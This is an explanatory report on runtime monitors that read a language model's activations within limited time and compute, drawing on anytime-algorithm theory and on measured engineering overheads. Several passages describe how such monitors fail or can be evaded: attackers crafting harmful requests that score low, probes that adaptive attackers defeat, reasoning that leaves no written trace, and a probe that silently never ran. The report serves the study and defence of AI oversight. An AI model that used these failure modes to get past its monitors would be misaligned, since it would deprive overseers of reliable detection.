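# Anytime interpretability: runtime monitors that read a model's internals under limited time and compute

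## What is a runtime monitor, and what would make one "anytime"?

A runtime monitor is a system that scores a language model's inputs, internals or outputs while people use the model, and can trigger an intervention. Many monitors read text. Others read the model's internals, which are the numbers it computes while producing text. Both kinds are limited by hardware costs, how long users will wait and how many alarms staff can investigate.

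An anytime monitor is one that its operator can stop at any moment and still get a usable verdict, which tends to improve with more time or computation. For example, a customs inspector with forty crates to check may have to stop after twenty. If she opened the most suspicious crates first and kept a running judgement, she can still say whether to hold the lorry, though with less confidence than after all forty. She would have no result yet if she had been collecting dust from every crate for a single laboratory test. Computer scientists call a procedure like the crate-by-crate search an anytime, or interruptible, algorithm, unlike a contract algorithm, which needs to know its time limit in advance.

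"Anytime interpretability" refers to a question rather than an established method. The question is whether engineers can build monitors of a model's internals that work like the crate-by-crate search, and which detections they lose as the budget shrinks. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) comes close with a single classifier that can stop computing after any of several terms, an approach it describes as dynamic monitoring.

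### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it produces them one at a time. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". The model looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for each token, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer works by addition, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain. An attention block gathers information from the current and earlier tokens and adds the result to the current token's vector. A feed-forward block then transforms the updated vector and adds its own result. If h₃ is a token's vector after layer 3, then

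h₄ = h₃ + (what attention adds in layer 4) + (what the feed-forward block adds in layer 4).

After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those numbers into probabilities. The model draws a token, most likely "Paris", appends it to the text and starts again.

An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. A model with 40 layers computes 40,000 activations when it reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The model computes these whether or not a monitor reads them, so a monitor that uses them can need very little extra compute.

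### Turning an activation into a score

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. The simplest is the linear probe, a weighted sum plus a constant:

s = w₀ + z·w

Here z is an activation, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and w₀ is the constant. Oldfield and colleagues take z to be the average of the activations of all tokens in a prompt, at one layer. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), then maps the score to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as an estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. The operator picks a threshold and acts on any prompt above it.

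To set the weights, developers collect prompts labeled "harmful" or "harmless", run the model on them, save the activations, and adjust w and w₀ until the probe's outputs fit the labels as well as they can. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) did this for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a layer in the middle of the model.

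A toy version with three dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let w₀ = −1 and w = (2, −1, 0.5), and set the threshold at 0.7. Prompt A has the activation z = (1.2, 0.4, 1.0), so

s = −1 + 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(s) ≈ 0.82.

The probe flags it. Prompt B, with z = (0.3, 0.9, 0.2), gets s = −1.2 and σ(s) ≈ 0.23, and passes. With a real activation, the sum has thousands of terms instead of three, but it is still a tiny fraction of the computation the model does for a single token.

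When a probe averages over a very long document, one harmful paragraph barely changes the mean, so the probe can miss it. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tried probes that score every token and keep the highest values, which stops the harmless text from diluting the signal.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space. When such a direction represents one concept, such as "this text is in French", researchers call it a feature. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions then have to overlap, and this causes interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), explains that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping features that are active on the same input. For instance, the score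 of a probe for malware requests might also rise on innocent questions about antivirus software.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to untangle the overlap by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder and decoder, in the form that *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives, compute

a = f(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec,

where h is the activation and ĥ the attempt to rebuild it. The list a is much longer than h, but nearly all its entries are zero for any one input. Each entry states how strongly one feature is present, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. A probe starts from a concept that somebody has chosen and labelled. A sparse autoencoder starts from unlabelled activations, and people work out afterwards what its features seem to mean.

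Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their proposed scale of evidence, because a property can be readable from an activation even if the model doesn't use it. Sparse autoencoders sometimes split one feature of the network into several. Worse, versions whose directions barely moved from their random starting points have scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A feature can still be a useful alarm signal, but its label is weak evidence about the model's actual reasoning. In practice, monitors built on sparse autoencoders also often need large encoders, while probes on raw activations lack inputs that a person can interpret, as Spanioli and David (2026) point out in *GateWatch*.

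### What a monitor does with a score

A monitor's score has an effect only if an action is attached to it. In *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), an open-source library for running probes inside live systems, a probe can return one of three signals: continue, flag or abort. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) lists stopping the task, escalating the request to a further check and calling in a human. Timing determines which of these actions are possible. An inline monitor runs as part of text generation and can stop the response before the next token or soon after. An asynchronous monitor runs alongside generation and adds no delay, but the user may have read the answer by the time it raises an alarm.

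Text-reading monitors are usually language models themselves. Llama Guard, for example, is a model fine-tuned to sort prompts and responses into hazard categories. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that language models now commonly review agents' actions, written reasoning or both. Such a monitor works with any model, including one its operator can reach only through another company's interface. A probe needs training data from the particular model it monitors and access to that model's internals, but it can score every token as the model processes it and sometimes flag a response before the model has written the troubling part.

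Gao proves that activations contain no information beyond what is in the text the model has processed. An activation is a fixed function of that text, so an ideal monitor with the same text and unlimited computation would do at least as well without the activations. The argument doesn't hold if the monitor has less text than the model, for instance if it isn't given the system prompt. When both have the same text, the advantage of activations is that they save computation. The model has already processed the text, and a probe reuses that work instead of repeating it as a second reader would.

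### Counting errors

Suppose that a monitor checks 10,000 requests in a day, of which 100 are harmful. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Even at that rate, 198 of the 278 alarms are false, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but usually lowers recall.

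Researchers often prefer a measure that requires no threshold, such as the AUROC. This is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

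An operator has to choose a threshold, normally one that allows very few false alarms, but the AUROC averages over many thresholds that nobody would use. On a benchmark of high-stakes prompts, Gao found that a monitor combining activations with text features reached an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of the positive cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. On a test of agents under attack, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 positive cases at the same setting. Gao had required at least 40 positive cases in advance, so the zero is not a precise estimate, but it still shows that a monitor can rank cases well and fail to raise useful alarms.

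### Four kinds of budget

A monitor's "budget" can mean any of four things, and a monitor may use little of one while using up another.

Compute is the arithmetic and memory the monitor uses. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every interaction with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. Their probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of its cost.

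Added delay is the extra time the user waits. For an inline probe, Khatri estimates it as roughly the number of activations read per token times the time to copy and score each one. Reading four layers at a tenth of a millisecond each would add 0.4 milliseconds per token, or a fifth of a second over a 500-token answer. An asynchronous probe uses the same compute but adds no delay.

How soon a monitor can give a verdict also depends on how many tokens it has to read first. A probe on the last token of the prompt can give one before the response begins. A monitor that needs 200 tokens of the response has to wait until the model has written them, even on faster hardware.

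The last budget is the number of false alarms an operator can tolerate, whether they block users' harmless requests or take up reviewers' time. At the counts in the table, a team that can review 100 alarms a day already has more than it can handle. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Gao calculates that a harmless task that passes through ten independent checks, each with a 5% false positive rate, has a 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm. In practice, successive scores for the same task are seldom independent, so the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Designers of anytime monitors have to account for this, because each point at which the monitor can raise an alarm adds another chance of a false one.

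The toy probe shows how stopping early can produce a wrong verdict. If it stops after the first of its three coordinates, prompt A scores 0.80 and prompt B scores 0.40, so both verdicts are the same as with all three. But a prompt C with z = (1.0, 1.5, 0.4) scores 0.73 after one coordinate, which is above the threshold, and 0.43 after all three, which is below it. Stopping early would therefore raise a false alarm. This can happen because training fitted the three weights to work together and did nothing to make the partial sums good classifiers. An ordinary probe always returns a number when interrupted, but that number may not give a usable verdict.

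### Why the question arises now

One reason to want an anytime monitor is to save compute. Most requests are benign, as Oldfield and colleagues note, so an operator who runs a language model as a monitor on every request spends nearly all of the monitoring compute on traffic that didn't need scrutiny. A monitor that could adjust its compute to what each request needs would waste less.

Text is also becoming a poorer source of evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. The problems would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only about six minutes' worth. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability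 across the model lifecycle?* that better-trained base models can do more reasoning without writing it out. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale, though they call their measures imperfect proxies.

Reasoning that a model does not write down still passes through its activations, so probes are an obvious way to monitor it, but they are not a ready-made replacement for monitoring what the model writes. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs trained on short prompts performed poorly on long ones, and that even their improved probes did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

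## What does the theory of anytime algorithms promise, and on what conditions?

Computer scientists developed the theory of anytime algorithms in the late 1980s for robots and medical systems that had to act before they could finish computing. Dean and Boddy coined the term in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). Their example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects emerge from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each object before it reaches the end of the belt. The robot is more likely to classify an object correctly if it analyses the image for longer, but it has less time for each object when the belt is crowded. A runtime monitor faces much the same problem with requests.

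For most of their analysis, Dean and Boddy assumed that a decision never loses value when the robot thinks about it for longer. The theory's main results rest on some version of that assumption, which is doubtful for classifiers.

In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz (1987) came to similar ideas from medicine. He objected that computer scientists mostly studied how long an algorithm takes to finish, as if an unfinished result were worthless. He wanted methods that reach the ideal answer given enough time, and whose value declines smoothly as computing time shrinks, a property he called graceful degradation. Because computers work in steps, he allowed small jumps in value, provided the jumps had a known limit.

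### Seven desirable properties

Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveyed the field and set out the properties that an anytime algorithm should ideally have.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Measurable quality | Somebody can determine how good an answer is, at least afterwards |
| Recognisable quality | The program can determine this quickly while it runs |
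| Monotonicity | More time never makes the answer worse |
| Consistency | Running time is a reliable guide to quality |
| Diminishing returns | Improvement is fastest at the start and then slows |
| Interruptibility | The program has an answer ready whenever it has to stop |
| Preemptability | The operator can pause and resume the program at little cost |

Interruptibility alone is of little use, since a program that returns random guesses until its last second is still interruptible. Recognisable quality is much more useful because it also provides monotonicity. A program that can measure the quality of each answer can keep the best one so far and return that instead of the latest.

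### Performance profiles

A performance profile gives an algorithm's expected answer quality for each amount of computation. Engineers usually obtain one by running the algorithm on many past problems and recording the results. For example, a delivery firm could test its planning program on several hundred past days, each with 100 parcels, and count how many parcels the current plan would deliver on time as the program runs.

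| Parcels on time | After 1 min | After 2 min | After 3 min | After 4 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% of days | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 80 | 40% | 50% | 40% | 35% |
| 100 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Average | 72 | 82 | 88 | 91 |

The bottom row is the expected profile. After one minute, the average is 0.5 × 60 + 0.4 × 80 + 0.1 × 100 = 72. The next three minutes add 10, 6 and 3 parcels in turn, so this planner has diminishing returns. The rest of the table is a probabilistic profile, Pr(q | t), the chance of getting quality q after running for time t. It also shows the risk of a bad result, which the average doesn't show. After three minutes, one plan in ten still delivers only 60 parcels on time.

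A conditional profile also accounts for input quality. If the address list is full of errors, three minutes of planning might yield 70 parcels delivered on time instead of 88. Such profiles matter when one algorithm's output is another's input, as in the systems that Zilberstein's survey concentrates on, and they matter for monitors too. A probe applied to only the first quarter of a response has poor input, and extra computation won't reveal what the rest contains. Its profile therefore depends on two budgets, compute and tokens read.

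Profiles also help when several decisions compete for one processor. For algorithms with diminishing returns, Dean and Boddy divide the available time into small slices and give each slice to the pending decision that gains most from it. If another second of computation would add three points to the expected value of one verdict and one point to that of another, the processor spends it on the first verdict. They showed that this schedule can get arbitrarily close to the best possible one if the slices are small enough.

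### Making a contract algorithm interruptible

A delivery planner that is a contract algorithm might use its time limit to decide how many streets to consider, and have no plan until it has considered them all. Stuart Russell and Zilberstein proposed a simple remedy in 1991. The algorithm runs with a limit of 1 second, then again from scratch with limits of 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. If it is interrupted, it returns the answer from the last run that finished.

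How much time does this waste? When the run of length 2ᵏ ends, the total time spent is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1.

The next run ends at 2ᵏ⁺² − 1, and until then the answer from the run of length 2ᵏ is the best available. The worst moment for an interruption is just before the next run ends, when the ratio of elapsed time to the length of the last finished run is almost

(2ᵏ⁺² − 1) / 2ᵏ = 4 − 1/2ᵏ,

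which is less than 4. An interruption after 14.9 seconds, for example, comes a tenth of a second before the 8-second run would have ended, and the user gets the 4-second answer. So whenever the interruption comes (after the first second), the answer is at least as good as the one the original algorithm would have produced if told to finish in a quarter of the time.

No other schedule on a single processor has a better worst case, as Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999) proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, give a proof for any number of processors, and for one processor it is short. Let Tₖ be the total time spent when the k-th run ends, and let r be the worst-case ratio. The k-th run has length Tₖ − Tₖ₋₁, and its answer has to serve until Tₖ₊₁, so

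Tₖ₊₁ ≤ r (Tₖ − Tₖ₋₁).

Dividing by Tₖ, and writing pₖ for the growth factor Tₖ₊₁/Tₖ, gives

pₖ ≤ r (1 − 1/pₖ₋₁).

If the growth factor is a constant p, then r must be at least p²/(p − 1). This expression is smallest at p = 2, where it equals 4, so doubling is the best constant factor. Varying the growth factor can't bring r below 4. If r were below 4, then r(1 − 1/p) would be less than p for every p above 1, so each growth factor would have to be smaller than the one before. The factors would then converge to a limit p of at least 1 that satisfies p ≤ r(1 − 1/p), which is impossible when r is below 4.

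With m processors sharing the runs, the best ratio falls to (m+1)^((m+1)/m)/m. This is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.9 for four, and it approaches 1 as processors are added, so extra hardware recovers some of the lost time. An operator who knows roughly when interruptions tend to come can also do better on average than plain doubling. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing showed how to choose the runs in that case.

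The factor of four would apply if an operator ran small, medium and large monitors in turn on the same request, each starting from scratch with about twice the computation of the last. The factor comes from repeated work. A nested monitor, such as the truncated polynomial classifiers of Oldfield and colleagues, repeats little because its later parts build on the earlier ones.

The proof also assumes that a longer run never gives a worse answer to the same problem. If longer runs are better only on average, the guarantee covers only average quality, and only if interruptions are unrelated to the content of the request. That last condition may well fail in monitoring. If harmful requests tend to be long and complicated, the monitor is most likely to run out of time on them, and a profile averaged over all traffic would overstate how well it handles them.

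### When to stop

An algorithm that can stop at any moment still needs a rule for when to stop. Horvitz considered a system that must decide whether to give a costly treatment to an intensive care patient whose breathing is deteriorating. A longer calculation gives a more precise probability that the patient has the condition, but the answer loses value while the patient waits, so its net value rises, peaks and then falls. Horvitz compared a slow method that becomes very precise with a rougher one that improves faster at first. The slow method reached a higher peak net value when urgency was moderate, but the rougher one did when the patient's oxygen level became critical. A tighter deadline can therefore change which method is best, as well as how long to run it.

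Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, turned this into a general procedure. In the simplest case the value of an answer of quality q at time t is its intrinsic value minus the cost of the time taken:

U(q, t) = U_I(q) − U_C(t).

Suppose each punctual parcel is worth £1 to the delivery firm, and each minute of planning costs £5 because the drivers are waiting. The expected profile then gives net values of £67, £72, £73 and £71 after one, two, three and four minutes. If the firm has to fix the planning time in advance, it should choose three minutes.

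It can do better by looking at the plan as it develops. That takes what Hansen and Zilberstein call a dynamic profile, Pr(qⱼ | qᵢ, Δt), the chance of reaching quality qⱼ after a further time Δt if the current quality is qᵢ. The rule is to continue as long as

Σⱼ Pr(qⱼ | qᵢ, Δt) · U(qⱼ, t + Δt) − U(qᵢ, t) > 0,

in other words, as long as the expected gain from one more step exceeds the cost of the delay. These dynamic figures fit the delivery planner's table:

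| Chance of improving in the next minute | After 1 min | After 2 min | After 3 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 60 parcels to 80 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| From 80 parcels to 100 | 50% | 40% | 25% |

If the plan delivers 80 parcels on time after two minutes of planning, another minute has a 40% chance of adding the other 20. That is worth £8 on average, more than the £5 the minute costs, so the planner continues. If the plan still delivers 80 a minute later, the expected gain from continuing is only £5, no more than the minute costs, so the planner stops. It should stop as soon as the plan delivers all 100. Following this rule brings in an average of £75.50 a day, compared with £73 for always planning for three minutes.

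The rule looks only one step ahead. Hansen and Zilberstein proved that this is enough if checking takes negligible time, the expected gain shrinks as quality rises, and each minute costs at least as much as the last. The rule fails when progress comes late. If a plan stuck at 60 parcels cannot improve in the next minute but will reach 100 in the one after, the rule stops immediately and gives up £40 to save £10. Hansen and Zilberstein cite a real example, in which a method for computing probabilities is expected to improve little for a while and then substantially. They solve this by working backwards from the last possible moment, calculating the best decision for every combination of time and quality, and storing the results in a table before the algorithm runs.

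Checking the delivery plan may also cost money. At £1 a check, looking every minute would bring in £72.90, slightly less than never looking. The best policy is to check once, after two minutes, and then stop if all the parcels are on time, run for one more minute if 80 are, and run for two more if 60 are. This brings in £74. Designers of monitors therefore have a reason not to add as many stopping points as possible, besides the extra false alarms that repeated checks can cause.

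### A monitor cannot see whether it is right

In the delivery example, the planner can count the parcels that its plan delivers on time. Planning programs can often measure the quality of their own solutions in this way. Hansen and Zhou (2007) describe a search method that continues after finding a first solution and produces a series of better ones that converges on the best. The program can compare two solutions and keep the better one.

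Even planners cannot always measure how good their answers are in absolute terms. Hansen and Zilberstein give the example of a salesman's route through a set of cities. The program can compute the length of its current route but doesn't have the length of the shortest possible route to compare it with. A 250-mile route could be perfect for one set of cities and terrible for another. A common substitute is an error bound, which guarantees that the answer is within a certain distance of the best.

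A monitor's verdict of "harmless" doesn't show whether the request was in fact harmless, and examining the activations for longer only produces another score. Developers can measure a monitor's accuracy on labelled examples before they deploy it, so in Zilberstein's terms its quality is measurable but not recognisable at run time. Its quality on a given request can only be estimated, either from its average performance profile in those tests or from its own confidence.

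Confidence scores are useful if they are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 10% of the requests that score 0.1 are harmful. Suppose 1,000 requests score 0.1 after a first stage that uses little compute, so about 100 of them are harmful. Suppose also that in past tests, a longer computation split such a group into 900 requests that scored 0.02 and 100 that scored 0.82. An operator who flags the second group can expect to catch 82 harmful requests and raise 18 false alarms. If each catch earns 10 points and each false alarm loses 5, the longer computation gains 820 − 90 = 730 points, or 0.73 per request. It is worth running if the penalty for its compute and delay is less than 0.73 points per request. The operator can therefore apply the stopping rule without knowing whether any particular request is harmful. The confidence thresholds in deployed cascades serve a similar purpose.

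The calculation is reliable only if present traffic resembles the requests used in past tests. Calibration describes groups of requests, and it can fail when the groups change. If attackers learn to write harmful requests that score 0.02, the longer computation will seem unnecessary in exactly the cases where the operator needs it. An error bound on a route holds no matter who chose the cities, but a calibrated score is not guaranteed to stay accurate when an attacker chooses the requests.

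### Why averages can rise while verdicts flip

A monitor might give the right verdict on 70 of 100 requests after its first stage and on 80 after its second. The second stage may have corrected ten mistakes and made no new ones, or it may have corrected twenty and made ten right verdicts wrong. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second case, letting the monitor run for longer can replace a right verdict with a wrong one.

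The usual way of training anytime classifiers lowers the average error without ensuring that every example improves. SpeedBoost, which Alexander Grubb and Drew Bagnell published in 2012, was an early general method. It builds a classifier as a sum of many small ones, adding at each step the candidate that reduces the training error most per unit of computing time. It would add a small classifier that cuts the error by 0.04 in one millisecond before one that cuts it by 0.06 in two. The resulting classifier can stop after any term, and its average error falls quickly. But the training error is a sum over all the examples, so a new term can raise the error on some examples if it lowers the error on others by more.

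In *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in early-exit networks. These networks have a small classifier at each of several depths, called exits, and can stop at any of them and give an answer. Their main example was MSDNet, an image classifier, tested on a standard set of pictures in 100 categories. Its average accuracy rose at every exit, but for about 30% of the pictures it gave the right answer at one exit and a wrong one later. For about a quarter, the probability it assigned to the true category fell by at least 50 percentage points along the way. For one picture, that probability was about 75% at the second exit, almost zero at the fourth, about 80% at the fifth and sixth, and almost zero again at the last.

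Jazbec and colleagues distinguish marginal monotonicity, where quality rises on average, from conditional monotonicity, where it rises for every input. MSDNet has only the first because it is trained to reduce the total error of all its exits over all the pictures, with no extra penalty when an exit gets a picture wrong that an earlier exit got right.

They tried two repairs, neither of which requires retraining. One is to cache the most confident answer so far and return that instead of the latest. A planner similarly keeps its best plan so far, but here confidence stands in for quality, so the method works only as well as confidence tracks quality. The toy probe's false alarm on prompt C shows how it can fail. The early score of 0.73 amounts to 73% confidence in "harmful". Using all three coordinates corrects the verdict, but the final score of 0.43 amounts to only 57% confidence in "harmless",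 so a cache would keep the false alarm however long the probe ran.

The other repair combines all the exits reached so far. In its strict form, each exit votes yes or no on every category, and a single no eliminates a category for good. The surviving categories share the probability equally, so each has 25% if four survive the first exit and 50% if two survive the second. The probability of a category that survives to the end never falls along the way, so if the true category survives, the network is conditionally monotone for that picture. But a mistaken vote can eliminate the true category. In a monitor with the categories "harmful" and "harmless", one early mistake could permanently rule out "harmful". The strict form also reduced average accuracy considerably, because the network has to guess among the surviving categories. Jazbec and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no votes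 with graded ones, which made reversals much rarer and kept average accuracy competitive but gave up the guarantee.

Marginal monotonicity is therefore a realistic aim for monitors. Developers can measure conditional monotonicity by counting how many correct verdicts a monitor later reverses on labelled requests, with separate counts for harmful and harmless requests.

### Choosing the budget before each run

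An operator who knows the available time before each run doesn't need an algorithm that can be interrupted. *SlackDrive* (Pei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for a driving model that has to plan a car's path within a fixed number of milliseconds. The car's computer also runs other programs, so the same calculation takes longer at some moments than at others. SlackDrive sets the budget by changing how many visual tokens, or pieces of the camera images, the model processes.

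Pei and colleagues first measure, once, how long each budget takes on an unburdened machine and how well the model plans with it. They discard any budget for which another is at least as fast and as good, and better in one respect. While the car drives, SlackDrive divides the time each run took by its normal time, which shows how busy the machine is, and keeps a running average μ of this ratio and a measure σ of how much it fluctuates. Before the next run, it picks the budget with the best planning score that satisfies

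L₀(b) · (μ + κσ) ≤ τ,

where L₀(b) is the normal time for budget b, τ is the time limit and κ sets the safety margin. Suppose three budgets normally take 50, 90 and 200 milliseconds, and recent runs give μ = 1.5, σ = 0.1 and κ = 2. The multiplier is 1.7, so the expected upper limits are 85, 153 and 340 milliseconds. With a time limit of 180 milliseconds, SlackDrive picks the middle budget. If none fits, it uses the fastest.

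The tests covered 4,966 driving scenes under a varying load, and a plan that arrived late scored zero. With a limit of 180 milliseconds, SlackDrive scored 83.3, against 81.1 for the best alternative, which always used 432 visual tokens. At 250 milliseconds the scores were 85.9 and 81.1, and at 340 milliseconds they were 87.8 and 86.2. The full model never finished within 180 milliseconds, so it scored zero at that limit. SlackDrive's advantage disappeared when the load jumped at random from moment to moment, because recent delays then did little to predict the next one.

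An operator could manage a monitor in the same way, with the number of layers or tokens it reads in place of visual tokens. Delay is easy to measure after every run, so that part of the method transfers directly. The quality estimate is an average from earlier tests, and SlackDrive does not account for whether a particular scene needs more computation. Pei and colleagues found 1,052 scenes in which a fixed budget of 135 visual tokens led to a collision and a budget of 432 did not. The two budgets' average scores, 63.0 and 81.1, do not identify those scenes. A monitor's average would be even less informative, because nearly all traffic is harmless. If harmful requests make up 1% of the total, a monitor could miss all of them and still be 99% accurate. The quality in a monitor's profile should therefore be recall at a fixed false positive rate, measured separately for each kind of harm.

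## What does reading a model's internals cost, and what happens when time runs out?

A performance profile shows how quality changes with computation, so an operator who wants one for a monitor has to know which steps take up the monitor's time. The serving software captures the activations while the model runs, moves them to the probe, runs the probe and acts on the score. A linear probe runs so quickly that the other three steps take nearly all the time.

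### Capturing the activations

Gao timed the capture on its own. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, copying one layer's activations added no measurable delay for a single request and 0.067% for a batch of eight. The copies used 4 to 41 MiB of memory, depending on text length. A forward pass, which takes the model through all its layers once, lasted about 26 milliseconds, so 0.067% of it would be under 20 microseconds. These figures leave out the probe, the 14-billion-parameter model Gao used as a text-reading comparison, human reviewers' time and the harm from wrongly blocking a task.

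They also come from a microbenchmark, and capturing activations is harder in software that serves many users at once. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, records its GPU operations in advance as CUDA graphs and replays them for every token. This saves the CPU time needed to launch each operation. But researchers usually read activations with a hook, a Python function that runs whenever a given layer finishes, and a replay skips hooks because it runs no Python code. An operator can turn the graphs off, which slows the whole model, or build the capture into the graphs.

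Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, compared monitoring with and without graphs on A100 GPUs. NNsight and TransformerLens, two research tools that work without graphs, lengthened the wait between tokens by 154% to 494%. OrigaMI, which compiles the monitoring into the graphs, reduced throughput, the number of tokens the server processes per second, by an average of 1.84% across four models and nine applications. Some of these applications read activations and others alter them. A probe that read a single layer caused one of the smallest reductions. Running six applications at once reduced throughput by 9.7%.

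Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, found a similar gap on an H100. They captured seven sets of activations at every layer and sent them all to CPU memory. Ordinary hooks slowed processing of a fixed set of prompts by 34% to 60%, while their own library, DMI-Lib, slowed it by 0.4% to 6.8%. With live requests, DMI-Lib slowed processing by about 6% on average. An early version of vLLM Hook, a plug-in from IBM, did much worse in the same live test, where users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 without it. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, have since rebuilt the plug-in to work inside CUDA graphs. They describe the remaining overhead as small but give no figure.

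How much capture slows a model therefore depends more on the engineering than on the probe. A small measured slowdown can also mean that the probe isn't running. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) gives an example from a server running a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Building an always-on probe into the server's graphs in the simplest way cut throughput by 52.8%. An attempt to reduce this slowdown by running the probe on one call in 64 failed because the Python test that selected those calls ran only while the server was recording its graphs. None of the recorded graphs contained the probe, so it caused no slowdown and collected no data for the entire workload.

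*Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a safeguard in which every capture also writes the current step number to the GPU's memory, to record that it ran. If a capture did not run, the server sends the user a fixed refusal instead of the answer.

Some optimisations remove the activations a monitor would read. When many prompts begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt, a server can store the results of processing that text and reuse them. The model then computes no new activations for the stored part, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt has nothing to read there. The design in *Language Model Security Modules* reads only the last token of the prompt, which vLLM always computes. Fast attention code likewise discards attention scores, which measure how much weight a token gives to each earlier one, as it runs. In Blum and colleagues' tests on prompts of 16,000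 tokens, recomputing the scores lengthened the wait between tokens by 22.7%, while a modified version of the attention code that kept only the large scores lengthened it by 4.9%.

### Moving them

An activation of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes 8 kilobytes, so a model with 32 layers produces 256 kilobytes of activations per token. If a server reads prompts at 20,000 tokens a second, exporting every activation means moving about 5 gigabytes a second from the GPU to the CPU.

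Yu and colleagues measured the overhead of this transfer separately from that of capture on a small Qwen model. While the model was reading prompts, DMI-Lib added 1.4% to the time each step took, and transfer made up 29% of that increase. While the model was writing, DMI-Lib added 5.1%, and transfer made up 67% of the increase. The transfer runs in the background, so the model can continue as long as the connection can carry data as fast as it is captured.

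With all 325 capture points switched on, including full attention patterns, the connection could not keep up, and processing time rose by 575–726%. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. The operator must then either stall the model until the data has been transferred or drop some of the data. DMI-Lib can stop observing the newest requests, or observe only requests that match a pattern the operator has chosen. In one test, this cut the overhead from 692% to 56%. The model still answers the unobserved requests, but no monitor reads their activations.

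Scoring on the GPU avoids most of this traffic, because a score takes a few bytes instead of thousands. OrigaMI runs its probes there and copies out only the results, when the GPU and CPU have to synchronise anyway.

### Scoring them

More elaborate probes take longer. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) gives timings for three probes that read every layer and every token of a prompt, on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The simplest probe takes the average or maximum of the activations. Another learns how much weight to give each token and layer, and the most complex uses attention to compare them with one another. The usual alternative is a guard model such as Llama Guard, which checks the prompt before the main model processes it. Each timing below covers checking the prompt, processing it and generating one token.

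| Monitor | Time per prompt | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 ms | |
| Pooling probe | 29.7 ms | 12% |
| Weighted probe | 30.9 ms | 17% |
| Attention probe | 40.3 ms | 52% |
| Guard model, 0.8 billion parameters | 88.3 ms | 234% |
| Guard model, 7 billion | 100.3 ms | 280% |
| Guard model, 8 billion | 123.2 ms | 366% |

The slower probes were better at detection. On a set of toxic chat prompts, the three probes scored 73.5, 80.5 and 84.5 on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. The smallest guard model scored 82.2. The percentages in the table look large partly because the test stopped after one token of output. These probes run once per prompt, so the attention probe would add the same 14 milliseconds to a 500-token response, a delay few users would notice.

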